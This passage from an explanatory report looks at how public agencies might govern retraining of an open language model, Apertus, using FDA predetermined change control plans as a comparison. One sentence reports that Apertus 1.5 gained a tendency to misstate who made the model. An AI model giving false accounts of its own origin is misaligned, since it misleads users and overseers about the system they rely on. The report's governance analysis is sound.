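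The Apertus team ran into two problems with serving software. One tool for converting checkpoints silently dropped a setting that the model uses to track word positions, and the converted models did worse than the originals. The hosting company Infomaniak also wrote software that processed several images or recordings together and padded the shorter ones with zeros, which changed the codes that the model received. Testing one image at a time would not have revealed this fault. The team now processes each item separately.

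After an incident, the agency should give the same input to its derivative and to the base model. If only the derivative fails, local training is the likely cause, and the agency or its contractor has to fix it. If both fail, the agency should also tell the publisher, because other agencies may have the same problem.

### Predetermined change control plans

An agency that retrains every few months can save time by agreeing on the tests in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need a new authorization before making a significant change to a device, but since December 2022, federal law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024.

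A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The explanation of how changes are made and tested covers the data, the retraining, the performance limits and how the update reaches users. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the changes pass the tests. The FDA wants the list to be short and specific, and a change outside it may need a new authorization.

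An agency could write a similar plan for its own retraining. A translation office's plan might allow it to add up to 5,000 checked passages in languages the tool already covers, using the same base model and training settings. The plan would name the test sets, the limits for each language and the official who signs. If the new version passed, the office could deploy it without another round of meetings. The plan would not cover a new language or a new kind of user.

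The comparison with a manufacturer fails for a new base version, because a manufacturer decides what to change and can describe it in advance, while an agency has no control over what the publisher changes. In September 2025, no agency could have written a plan for Apertus 1.5 that covered images, sound, a doubled vocabulary and a new tendency to misstate who made the model. An agency could have set its translation tests and limits in advance, but it would still have had to look for faults that nobody had listed.

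Agencies also have no equivalent of the FDA, an outside regulator that examines a manufacturer's plan and can act if the manufacturer ignores it. An agency answers only to itself for following its plan, and the American rules on high-impact AI require only a reviewer from inside the agency. The EU's AI Act comes somewhat closer to the FDA's approach. For high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In many cases, though, the provider carries out that assessment itself.

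A medical device also has a narrow purpose, such as finding a certain kind of tumor in a scan, and doctors can check its results against later diagnoses. A language model can fail in ways unrelated to its purpose, so an agency's plan should include tests of refusals and other general behavior even when the planned change is only a few thousand new translations.
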